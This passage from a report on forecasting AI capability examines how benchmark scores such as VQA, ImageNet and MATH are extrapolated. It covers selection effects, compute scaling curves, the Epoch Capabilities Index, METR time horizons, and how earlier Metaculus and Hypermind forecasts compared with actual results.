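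The early ImageNet scores gave no sign that the next winner, AlexNet, would cut the error rate to about 16% in 2012. A forecaster who had learned to expect sudden jumps from ImageNet, or slower progress from VQA, would have made a worse forecast for the other benchmark.

### Selection effects in a record of best scores

A chart of best scores shows only the highest results, so it can rise even if the typical system does not improve. Suppose the scores of contest entries follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points. The best of five entries is then on average 2.3 points above the mean, and the best of fifty is 4.5 points above. If the number of teams grows from five to fifty in a year, the best score rises by about 2.2 points even though the average entry is no better. The effect fades once the number of teams stops growing rapidly. Going from fifty teams to a hundred would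 add only about half a point.

Real entries can differ more than in this example. Goyal and colleagues note that the top ten entries in the 2016 VQA contest differed by 3.48 points on yes/no questions and 10.58 points on "other" questions. The winner's scores were therefore a poor guide to what a typical system could do that year.

Errors that raise a score also last longer on a best-score chart than errors that lower it, because an inflated score is harder to beat and stays at the top until someone beats or removes it. Eckersley and Nasser's ImageNet table includes an error rate of 4.58% from April 2015, marked "withdrawn". Keeping that result on the chart makes systems appear to pass the trained-human level eight months earlier than the December 2015 contest result suggests.

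The first year or so of a benchmark also tends to include gains that researchers can make only once. Teney and colleagues used more than 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to try variations of their network. When they removed nine of its features one after another, its score on the validation questions fell from 63.15% to 52.52%. The score fell 3.8 points when they went back from detected objects to a grid, 1.6 when they used a more common type of function between the network's layers, and 1.1 when they left out additional training questions from Visual Genome. Once a team has adopted such improvements, it has to find new ones to keep improving at the same pace.

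Adding training data has a similar limit. The network already performed reasonably with 10% of the data, and its score rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount, so each gain of the same size requires multiplying the data by the same factor. VQA v2 had about 650,000 questions with public answers, so another tenfold increase would have been expensive.

Benchmark designers introduce another selection effect. They tend to choose tasks just beyond what current systems can do, because a test is of little use if every system scores near zero or has already mastered it. VQA's question writers, for example, were told to stump an imaginary robot. If scores follow something like a logistic curve, a new benchmark will often start on the steep middle part of the curve, and the first gains will be larger than later ones.

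Forecasters introduce another selection effect when they pick a benchmark because its score has just jumped. Big jumps usually come partly from a large ensemble, an unusually good contest entry or a sudden increase in attention, so the next gain is likely to be smaller. Forecasters can reduce this effect by choosing benchmarks before looking at their scores and by comparing single models trained on similar amounts of data.

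### Time from launch to human level

Some forecasters ignore the shape of the curve and count how long models took to reach human level on earlier benchmarks. *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), by Douwe Kiela and three co-authors, charts such histories. It was published by Contextual AI, which builds AI systems for businesses, and updates a 2021 figure that Kiela and his co-authors say scientists and publications had used to show that AI was accelerating.

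The charts put all benchmarks on the same vertical scale:

normalised score = (score − human score) / |starting score − human score|.

Rescaling sets the starting score, which is the best one in the paper that introduced the benchmark, to −1 and the human score to 0. For VQA v2, MCB's starting score of 62.27% is 18.51 points below the human baseline. Up-Down's 70.34% becomes −0.56, Alibaba's 81.26% becomes 0.03, and the record of 84.30% becomes 0.19.

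The scale makes it easy to see when a benchmark's line crosses zero, the human score, but equal heights on two benchmarks' lines don't mean equal ability. If v1's line starts from the 2015 system's 58.2%, MCB is at −0.67 on v1, about a third of the way to the human score. On v2, MCB is at −1 because that line starts from its score, not because the system got worse.

The date of the crossing also depends on which human baseline is used, as it does for VQA v2. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used two baselines for ImageNet. The untrained baseline came from five people who tried the task without a time limit and got between 74% and 89% of the pictures right, with a median of 81%. The trained baseline came from the better of two expert annotators, who had practised on several hundred pictures and then got 5.1% of 1,500 test pictures wrong.

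AlexNet passed the untrained median in 2012 and another system passed the trained annotator in 2015, so crossing the range between them took three years. This figure depends on very few people, whom AI Impacts did not choose at random. The 2011 contest winner had already beaten the weakest of the five untrained people by a fraction of a point, and the 2013 winner, with 11.7% errors, was still slightly worse than the best of them. Systems could therefore be said to have reached "untrained human level" in any year from 2011 to 2014.

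The starting date makes an even bigger difference. AI Impacts counts more than 14 years from the first attempts to the untrained level because it starts with LeNet, an image classifier from 1998. The ImageNet database appeared in 2009 and its contest began in 2010, so counting from the first contest gives two years. The shorter figure leaves out all the progress in image recognition before the benchmark existed.

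The accuracy of a forecast made by counting years depends largely on the comparison chosen. ImageNet systems took five years from the first contest to reach the level of a trained human. Adding five years to VQA v2's full release in April 2017 gives 2022, close to the actual date of August 2021. Adding the two years that ImageNet systems took to reach the level of an untrained human gives 2019. The VQA human baseline came from ordinary online workers rather than trained experts, so a forecaster would have had good reason to choose the two-year figure, even though it was less accurate.

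### Why shorter benchmark lives need not mean faster progress

According to Contextual AI, systems reached human level on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, within a year of its launch, and even faster on SuperGLUE, which its designers had meant to last longer. This looks like a sharp acceleration compared with ImageNet, where reaching human level took five years.

How long a benchmark lasts depends on the initial gap to the human baseline as well as on how fast scores rise. The first system in the VQA v1 record was 25.1 points below the human baseline, and MCB was 18.5 points below it on v2. If scores rose by a steady 8 points a year on both, systems would reach the baseline in 3.1 years on v1 and 2.3 years on v2, which is about a quarter less time.

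Later benchmarks can also benefit from methods that developers created for other purposes. A team can adapt a large pretrained model to a new test within weeks. The rapid rise in scores that follows comes partly from years of earlier work that the new chart omits, just as ImageNet's chart omits the years between LeNet and ImageNet. In that case, the benchmark's short life reflects how quickly researchers applied existing abilities to the test, and it is weak evidence of how quickly those abilities are growing.

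Averages of benchmark lives are also biased because the longest-lived recent benchmarks haven't been solved yet. Suppose half of all benchmarks are solved after two years and half after six, whatever their launch date, and someone calculates the average life at the end of 2023. All the benchmarks launched at the start of 2016 have been solved, so their average is four years. Of those launched at the start of 2020, only the ones that took two years have been solved, so their average is two years. Benchmark lives seem to have halved, although nothing has changed. To avoid this bias, the calculation has to include unsolved benchmarks, for example by comparing the share of each year's benchmarks that systems solved within two years.

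Replaced benchmarks cause a similar difficulty. When VQA v2 replaced v1 in 2017, the best v1 score in the record used here was still about 17 points below the human baseline. V1 therefore can't contribute to an average of how long benchmarks take to reach that baseline, but leaving it out would remove an example of slow progress.

Benchmarks can also last longer while systems improve faster, if designers make the new tests hard enough. Contextual AI describes how researchers followed GLUE and SuperGLUE with much harder tests. They also began to evaluate models with few or no worked examples, whereas earlier systems had often trained on many examples of the task. The curves then became slightly less steep. That flattening is no better evidence of a slowdown than SuperGLUE's short life is of acceleration. To detect either one, researchers have to track systems across several benchmarks on a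 common scale that accounts for each test's difficulty.

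## Combining many benchmarks into one trend

The 2017 forecasts for VQA v2 relied on two scores from one benchmark. Researchers have since tried to find longer, more reliable trends by pooling many models and benchmarks. Some predict scores from the computing power used in training, some place models and benchmarks on a common ability scale, and some measure how long a task a model can complete. Almost all of this work concerns language models, so its relevance to visual question answering depends on how much of it involves images.

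### Predicting scores from training compute

A chart of scores over time contains no information about why they rose. One major reason is that developers use more training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). For most language models a simple estimate is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

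where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens needs about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

To predict benchmark scores, researchers can fit the same logistic curve as before, with the logarithm of compute in place of the date:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* log₁₀(compute).

Suppose models score 30% at 10²² FLOP and 50% at 10²³. The logit rises from −0.85 to 0, so the curve predicts 70% at 10²⁴ and about 84% at 10²⁵. Developers choose how much compute to use, unlike the date, so they can use this curve to forecast a planned model's score.

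David Owen tested such curves in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), using published results from many models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), he found the logistic form the most accurate. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues summarise his result as moderate predictability and add that forecasts are especially hard before models reach the steep part of the curve. At that stage all scores are close to zero or chance, and many different curves fit them.

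The VQA record shows how unreliable a compute forecast can be when it rests on too little data. If the training data stay the same, compute grows in proportion to a network's size. VinVL's two sizes scored 75.95% and 76.52%, and a logit line through those scores reaches the human baseline with a network about 10,000 times larger than the bigger of the two. The same method applied to UNIMO's two scores, 73.79% and 75.06%, gives a network 300 times larger. The two systems' gains differ by 0.7 points, but the forecasts differ by a factor of more than 30. Both forecasts also assume that only size changes, whereas VQA teams kept changing their designs and training data.

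### Predicting hard tests from easy ones

Training compute predicts ability poorly across developers, because some get much more ability out of the same compute. Many companies also keep their training compute secret. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) therefore used scores on common benchmarks to predict scores on harder ones.

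The researchers collected results for 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a group of models that differ in size but share a training recipe. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. They then used principal component analysis to find a few weighted sums of the scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first sum, close to an average of all eight scores, captured nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second that emphasises mathematics and programming, and a third for programming, raised the total to about 97%.

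Call these three sums *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃. Within one family, each sum rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

*S* = *θ* log(compute) + *ν*,

with different values of *θ* and *ν* for each family. Accuracy on a harder benchmark then follows a logistic curve shared by all families:

*p* = *h* / (1 + e^−(*β*₁*S*₁ + *β*₂*S*₂ + *β*₃*S*₃ + *α*)),

where *h* is a maximum between 0.8 and 1, and came out as 1 in most of the experiments. Making a prediction requires a model's scores on the easy benchmarks, but not its compute.

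To test the method, the researchers fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. They chose tasks, such as unscrambling the letters of a word, that earlier work had described as "emergent", meaning that models perform near chance up to some size and then improve abruptly. Predictions from the benchmark scores had a much lower mean squared error than predictions from compute. With so many models, the abrupt jumps looked like steep but smooth curves.

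The best evidence for the method comes from predictions that Ruan and colleagues published in May 2024 and checked four months later against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than the models used for fitting. The curves still fit the results on the emergent tasks. The evidence on agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) is more limited. The researchers predicted GPT-4's results from weaker models, but the held-out set contained only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

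The 97% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because the 77 models differed enormously in size. If someone tested children aged 3 to 15 on spelling, arithmetic and long jump, a single number would explain most of the differences in all three, because older children do better at all of them, but it would explain much less among children of the same age. None of the eight benchmarks contains a picture, so the analysis could not have found a separate component for vision even if one exists.

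Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, added dates to this approach. They compared six forecasting methods on past results from 38 models. They made their final forecasts by predicting a model's Elo rating (a score based on people's choices between pairs of answers) from its release date, then predicting its benchmark results from that rating. They forecast that at the start of 2026 the best agents would score 87% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and that agents built with little effort to get the best out of the model would score 54%. They warned that the method left out recent gains from letting models compute for longer while answering.

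### Where these predictions break down

Performance on many tasks doesn't follow a simple curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance relates to pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. After a suitable transformation, the relationship was close to a straight line in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend.

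An average over many tasks can rise smoothly even when some of the tasks level off or get worse with scale. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) makes this point and uses a neural network instead of a logistic curve to predict task accuracy. It reports that the network outperformed logistic curves by 44% on average over 66 tasks. However, the network needs a model's loss on individual tokens, which outsiders can rarely get for commercial models.

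How far a trend is extrapolated also matters. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) set aside the results of a model trained with 2.16 × 10²² FLOP and predicted them from models trained with less compute. The forecasts were useful if they included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted curve became unreliable. That range came from one family of models on one benchmark, so it may be different elsewhere.

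A forecaster can't fit a trend to a benchmark on which every small model scores zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this problem by showing the models part of a solution. A small model may fail a mathematics problem but solve it when given most of the working. The researchers fit a surface to accuracy at different amounts of compute and help, then use it to predict accuracy with no help. They report a low error for the fit itself, which is an easier test than forecasting much larger models.

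Differences in training data also make models harder to compare. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), pretraining loss corresponds closely to ability across model sizes and designs as long as the pretraining data stay the same. Competing developers use different data and seldom publish them, so a forecaster can't assume that the same loss means the same ability. Some developers also train on material that resembles the test. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier work which found that this can make scores look more predictable while confusing the effects of compute with those of time. A later model may do better at the same compute simply because its developers had learned which tests people cared about.

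Observational scaling laws also need an almost complete table of scores. The tables that Ruan and colleagues released were missing fewer than 5% of their scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tested the method on a public table missing 76.7% of its scores, in which some benchmarks had results for only two models. A separate method for filling in missing scores did better. Its developers still consider observational scaling laws better suited to predicting the scores of a model stronger than any in the table, which is what forecasters usually want to do.

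Even a well-tested relationship may fail outside the range where it was observed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the link between compute and performance has held over six orders of magnitude of model size, but calls it an empirical regularity that may break down at larger scales. It cites GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though it improved about as much as scaling laws predicted.

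### A common scale for models and benchmarks

Ho and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute Epoch AI, use neither compute nor dates to estimate ability. They give each model *m* an ability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−*α*(*C* − *D*)).

When ability equals difficulty, a model should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as ability passes that point.

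Suppose the slope is 1 and a model's successor has an ability of 3 instead of 2. The gain in points depends on the benchmark:

| Difficulty | Score at ability 2 (%) | Score at ability 3 (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1 | 95.3 | About 7 |
| 2.5 | 37.8 | 62.2 | About 24 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 4.7 | About 3 |

Someone who watched only one of these benchmarks might conclude that progress was ending or had barely begun, depending on whether they chose the easiest or the hardest.

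Two benchmarks from different years can be linked if some models have been tested on both. Suppose an old benchmark has difficulty 0, and all slopes are 1. Model A scores 73% on it, so its ability is 1. Model A also scores 38% on a newer benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 1.5. Model B comes out later and scores 82% on the newer benchmark, but nobody tests it on the old one. Its ability is therefore 3, two units above A's, and it would probably score about 95% on the old benchmark.

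With real data, the slopes are also unknown, so one shared model isn't enough. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer program adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared error between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values.

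The benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or its unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues set the zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5's ability of 2.65 therefore means little by itself, but the gaps between models can be meaningfully compared. The gap from GPT-4 (1.60) to GPT-4.5 (2.09) is about half a unit, and the gap from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is slightly larger.

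The two versions of VQA can be linked in this way. If both have a slope of 1, v2 is harder than v1 by 0.18 units based on MCB's scores (66.5% on v1 and 62.27% on v2) and by 0.16 based on those of the improved 2015 system (58.16% and 54.22%). With a difference of 0.17, Up-Down's 70.34% on v2 is equivalent to about 73.8% on v1. The linked record then rises by 7.3 points between June 2016 and July 2017, compared with 3.8 points if the two versions' scores are mixed without adjustment.

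The agreement between the two systems is encouraging, but a single difficulty for each benchmark can't capture that v2 penalises guessing more in some systems than in others. The result is a better approximation than mixing raw scores, but it still relies on two systems, one of which apparently used an ensemble on v1.

### What the common scale found

Ho and colleagues estimate that the ability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They repeated the calculation 100 times with some benchmarks randomly removed. The median was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore doesn't depend on one or two unusual benchmarks, though it could still depend on the kinds of benchmarks in the collection.

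They also checked whether developers had inflated their scores by concentrating on well-known benchmarks. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that a major developer had reported than on others. This difference equals two or three months of progress at 0.55 units a year, and was not statistically significant.

The fit is good overall but uneven. The formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25. Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because most models still score near zero on them. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted held-out scores about as well as the logistic curve, so the logistic shape isn't essential.

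Extending the trend by three years gives an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028. Ho and colleagues call this forecast naive. They tested an earlier version by fitting a straight line to the data up to September 2024, and it slightly underestimated the next year's models. They chose that cutoff as the worst possible moment, just before the first reasoning models, but a real forecaster can't avoid making predictions at such moments.

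### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The ECI uses the same formula but different units. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now set at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model is placed relative to these two. One of Ho and colleagues' units equals roughly 24 to 29 ECI points, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used.

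The current method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores, after adjustment to a common scale, are between 10% and 90%. Scores near 0% or 100% are little help in judging which of two models is better.

Because benchmarks have different slopes, the same model improvements can look slow on one and sudden on another. WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning programs for unusual problems, has the same estimated difficulty as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but its slope is 0.08, compared with 0.21 for ARC-AGI. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points, compared with about 13 for the same increase on ARC-AGI.

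These are some of the index values that Epoch AI has published for models that set a record on release:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |

The best score has since reached 173, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has 152 points. It ranked second of 148 models at its release and has fallen to 61st of 240.

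The intervals are wide enough to matter in the short run. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1 differ by two points, and their intervals overlap, so a yearly rate calculated from those two models alone could be almost any number. The current record is 36 points above o1-mini, a gap several times the width of any interval in the table. Epoch AI also warns that values can shift slightly whenever it adds data, even for old models, so scores from different editions of the index shouldn't be plotted together.

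### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI calculates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by only 6 points a year. It is hard to tell whether the pace has really changed, because a trend line that can bend will always fit past data at least as well as a straight one.

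Ho and colleagues tested an automatic detector for such bends in the trend. When progress doubled in speed in artificial data, the detector usually reported it within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the speed had not changed. In the real data, it found a bend in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just under their threshold of 2 for a detection. Given the false-positive rate, this result alone would be weak evidence of an acceleration.

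Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published on 16 April, used a stricter test, in which each curve had to predict results it had not seen. The researchers applied it to four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task a model can complete
- an index built from answers to individual questions on several mathematics benchmarks
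- a similar index for WeirdML V2

They fitted eight kinds of curve to each. The simplest was a single straight line. A second allowed one bend, and a third used separate straight lines for reasoning models and the rest. The other five rose at an increasing rate, and the last of these was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to some date and compared its predictions with later results. They then added one more observation to the fitting data and repeated the process until they ran out of data. Their main measure of success, chosen in advance, was the average error over the following six months. Because frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, they prepared the data in four ways and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

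On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several of the upward curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the comparison supports an acceleration but doesn't establish how fast progress is now or whether it is still speeding up. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's limit of five attempts without outside tools doesn't suit what developers have trained models to do. It also notes that it had only about a year of earlier data, which might be too little to detect a change.

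The winning curve benefited from hindsight. The researchers knew in 2026 that the release of reasoning models was a sensible place to split the data, but a forecaster in the summer of 2024 would have had no line for reasoning models. The test is therefore better evidence that the pace of progress changed than that forecasters can predict such a change.

The acceleration is also weak evidence about vision because the three measures that sped up depend heavily on mathematics and programming. In those fields, a computer can check answers automatically and developers can easily reward correct ones in training. Epoch AI cautions that other tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

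### How one number can absorb slow progress in vision

None of the 38 benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' study is a standard VQA test. Five clearly involve pictures, video or screens: Video-MME, GeoBench (working out where a picture was taken), a visual physics test, and OSWorld and OSUniverse (both on operating a computer). A couple of others, such as ScienceQA, can include images. If the ECI has a similar mix, about one in eight of its benchmarks requires visual input.

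With that mix, slow visual progress would hardly affect the total. Suppose a model's ability on the other 33 benchmarks rose by 0.55 units a year and its ability on the five visual ones by 0.25. If all the benchmarks counted equally, the overall rate would be

(33 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.25) / 38 = 0.51 units a year,

which is well inside the confidence interval for 0.55.

Comparing predicted and actual scores on the visual benchmarks might seem to be the way to catch this, but the formula can hide a steady lag there too. Suppose every model's visual ability is half its general ability, and a picture benchmark with slope 1 has a difficulty of 1.5 on the visual scale. Its score depends on 0.5*C* − 1.5, which is the same as 0.5 × (*C* − 3):

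| General ability | Visual ability | Actual score (%) | Prediction with slope 0.5 and difficulty 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 37.8 | 37.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 62.2 | 62.2 |

The calculation fits the scores perfectly, but it represents vision improving at half the speed of everything else as a hard benchmark with a shallow slope. A shallow slope could mean that the test's questions vary widely in difficulty, which is the usual interpretation, but it could equally mean that models acquire the skill slowly. The overall scores can't distinguish between the two.

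A lag is visible only if it changes over time or differs between models. Ho and colleagues found such a difference on GeoBench, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several of Anthropic's Claude models did worse. On SWE-bench Verified, some of the differences were reversed. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which he found a second component that he called "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Two models with the same ECI can therefore differ considerably in visual ability.

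Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, but none for vision. A vision index built the same way would have to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, because Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 in every field. Epoch AI says that the results can't be used to compare long-term trends between fields. They can show that a model is unusually good at mathematics for its general level, or that one developer's models have caught up.

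Adding VQA v2 to the index would not add the systems that competed on it between 2017 and 2022, because the index requires four scores per system and they took hardly any of its other tests. If Epoch AI relaxed that rule and tested some current models on VQA v2, it could estimate the benchmark's difficulty and place the old systems on the index using their VQA v2 scores alone. But the "general" ability estimate for ONE-PEACE, which scored 82.52%, would then be based entirely on answering questions about photographs, which does not test whether it could write a program.

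### Measuring tasks in human time

An ECI value has no meaning outside the index. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a unit anyone can understand, the time a task takes a person. It records how long skilled people need for each task, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

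Suppose the fitted curve gives a model an 80% chance of success on tasks that take people 15 minutes and a 20% chance on tasks that take them four hours. The horizon is halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, √(15 × 240) = 60 minutes. The model doesn't need an hour to do a task that takes people an hour, and it may fail many shorter tasks.

According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the tasks come from three collections: machine learning research problems, mostly longer software tasks, and small tasks that involve operating software. None of them is a VQA benchmark. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) got the same figure, 196 days, when it combined older estimates with those from a new version of its tasks. Epoch AI estimates that the horizon's growth sped up by 40% from October 2024, and the ECI's by 90% from April 2024.

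Ho and colleagues found that their ability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon. A single benchmark typically explained less, with a median of 62% among the 18 with enough data. The common scale is therefore a good substitute for METR's measure. However, both rely heavily on programming, so they support each other less than the 85% suggests, and both could miss the same weakness in vision.

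METR looked for such weaknesses in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which estimated time horizons on other benchmarks using rougher data on human times. In programming, mathematics contests and science questions, models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes, and these doubled every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, which require a model to operate programs or websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes elsewhere would therefore have a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes on these benchmarks.

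If horizons double every four months in both areas, a gap of that size amounts to about two years of progress. METR's main chart in 2025 did not show this gap. METR says that results on individual benchmarks are noisy, so the factor of 40 to 100 is approximate.

Poor visual perception is only one possible cause of failures on OSWorld. Epoch AI found that about a third of the benchmark's tasks require several applications, such as downloading a file in one program and processing it in another. A model can read the screen correctly and still lose track of the steps or click in the wrong place. In preliminary results from METR's comparison, models had about the same time horizon on video understanding as on software tasks, which is evidence against a general weakness in vision.

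The gap has probably also changed since then. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives an Anthropic-reported score of 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1 for Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. The figure is the developer's own, comes from a newer version of the test, and can't be converted into a horizon without knowing how long the tasks take people. Even so, the score makes it unsafe to assume that computer use still lags as far behind as in 2025.

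METR's main measure now has a saturation problem too. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached that level in 2026. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so estimating it requires enough tasks that the model fails about half the time. When a model completes nearly all the long tasks, METR has to extend the curve past the longest ones, and small changes in a few results can move the horizon by hours. If METR can give only lower bounds for successive models, the growth rate can't be measured.

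Longer tasks would fix that problem for software, but the measure would still not suit VQA. A person answers nearly every VQA question within seconds, so the questions hardly differ in length. A model can still fail these quick questions, for example by confusing a kite with a bird. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

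## How past forecasts of benchmark scores turned out

The 2017 forecasts for VQA v2 worked through earlier were reconstructed after the results were known. Forecasts published in advance are a better test of whether benchmark scores are predictable. Web searches turn up no such forecasts of VQA scores from prediction platforms, expert surveys or researchers, so there seem to be none to check.

### Forecasts about images

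The closest thing to a past forecast of benchmark scores comes from Metaculus, a website where people submit forecasts and earn points for accuracy. In *By what date will an AI system demonstrate human-level accuracy*, 14 people estimated when AI would extract data from all types of charts as accurately as a person. Their median date was 7 September 2025, and the middle half of their probability ran from March 2025 to November 2026. This is little evidence of forecasting skill because there were so few forecasters and the outcome is not known.

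Forecasts for other vision benchmarks can be compared with actual results. In early 2021, Metaculus users predicted what the best object detection score would be in two years on COCO, the image collection that supplied VQA's photographs. They predicted 62.8, and the actual best score was 65.4 (Metaculus, *What will the state-of-the-art object detection performance on COCO be*, 2021).

Forecasters also predicted an index of image-classification performance. Metaculus (2020) lists a forecast of 116 for June 2021 and a result of 118.29, so progress was faster than expected. For January 2022, Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2021) lists a forecast of 124 and a result of 121.13, so progress was slower than expected. Published records of these two results differ by about 2.6 points. Adding that difference to both results would roughly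 double the first error and almost eliminate the second.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two were language benchmarks, MATH, which contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The other two were vision benchmarks. Systems recognise actions in short videos for Something Something v2, and classify small pictures altered slightly to fool them for adversarial CIFAR-10.

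Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, compared the first year's forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 (%) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1 | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0 | Somewhat above the forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4 | Somewhat below the forecast |

The forecasters had also given probabilities for the whole range of possible scores. Both language results fell in the far tails, where they had put almost no probability. The two vision results were less surprising, and the forecasts missed them in opposite directions.

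Four benchmarks are too few to establish that vision is more predictable than language or mathematics. MATH also had far more room for a large error. When the contest began, the best score was 6.9% and few teams had tried the benchmark. A forecast of 12.7% can be too low by up to 87 points, compared with at most 27 for a forecast of 73%.

The size of the MATH error also depended on the date of one announcement, since forecasting a best score partly means forecasting when results will be published. On 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts fell due, Google announced its Minerva model, which raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%. The forecast of 12.7% was therefore almost 38 points too low, but a day earlier it would have been almost six points too high.

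The 2022 jump in the MATH score surprised nearly everyone. The contest forecasters had expected the score to rise by 0.67 logits, but it rose by 2.61, nearly four times as much. Steinhardt had thought their MATH forecasts were too high. He also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, to predict the MATH score for 2026, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast.

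Part of the overconfidence may have come from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval if the software had allowed wider distributions. He did not blame the software for his MATH forecast, which he called quite poor.

### Better forecasts in the second year

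The original forecasts for 2023 were no more accurate. According to AI Digest's *How fast is AI improving?* (2023), the contestants predicted in 2021 that the best MATH score would reach 21% by 2023, but it reached about 70%.

People who made new forecasts in 2022 could take Minerva into account. Steinhardt graded his own July 2022 predictions and those of three other groups in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result was at the 66th, so both were close to the middle of what he had expected. The Metaculus forecasts were similar and, in his judgement, slightly better.

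Simple extrapolation would have done much worse on MATH. For June 2023, a straight line through the August 2021 and June 2022 scores gives close to 100%, a logit line gives about 95%, and assuming no further progress gives 50.3%. These forecasts are off by 19 to about 30 points. Steinhardt had instead considered how much each likely improvement, such as larger models or better prompts, might add. When he later checked this reasoning, he found that he had named most of the right causes but had forgotten that new models would train on more data.

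The Hypermind forecasters again missed on MMLU, where the result was far above their predicted range. Their median forecast was 72.5% in the summer of 2022, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would score 74.2%. The MATH result fell within their range.

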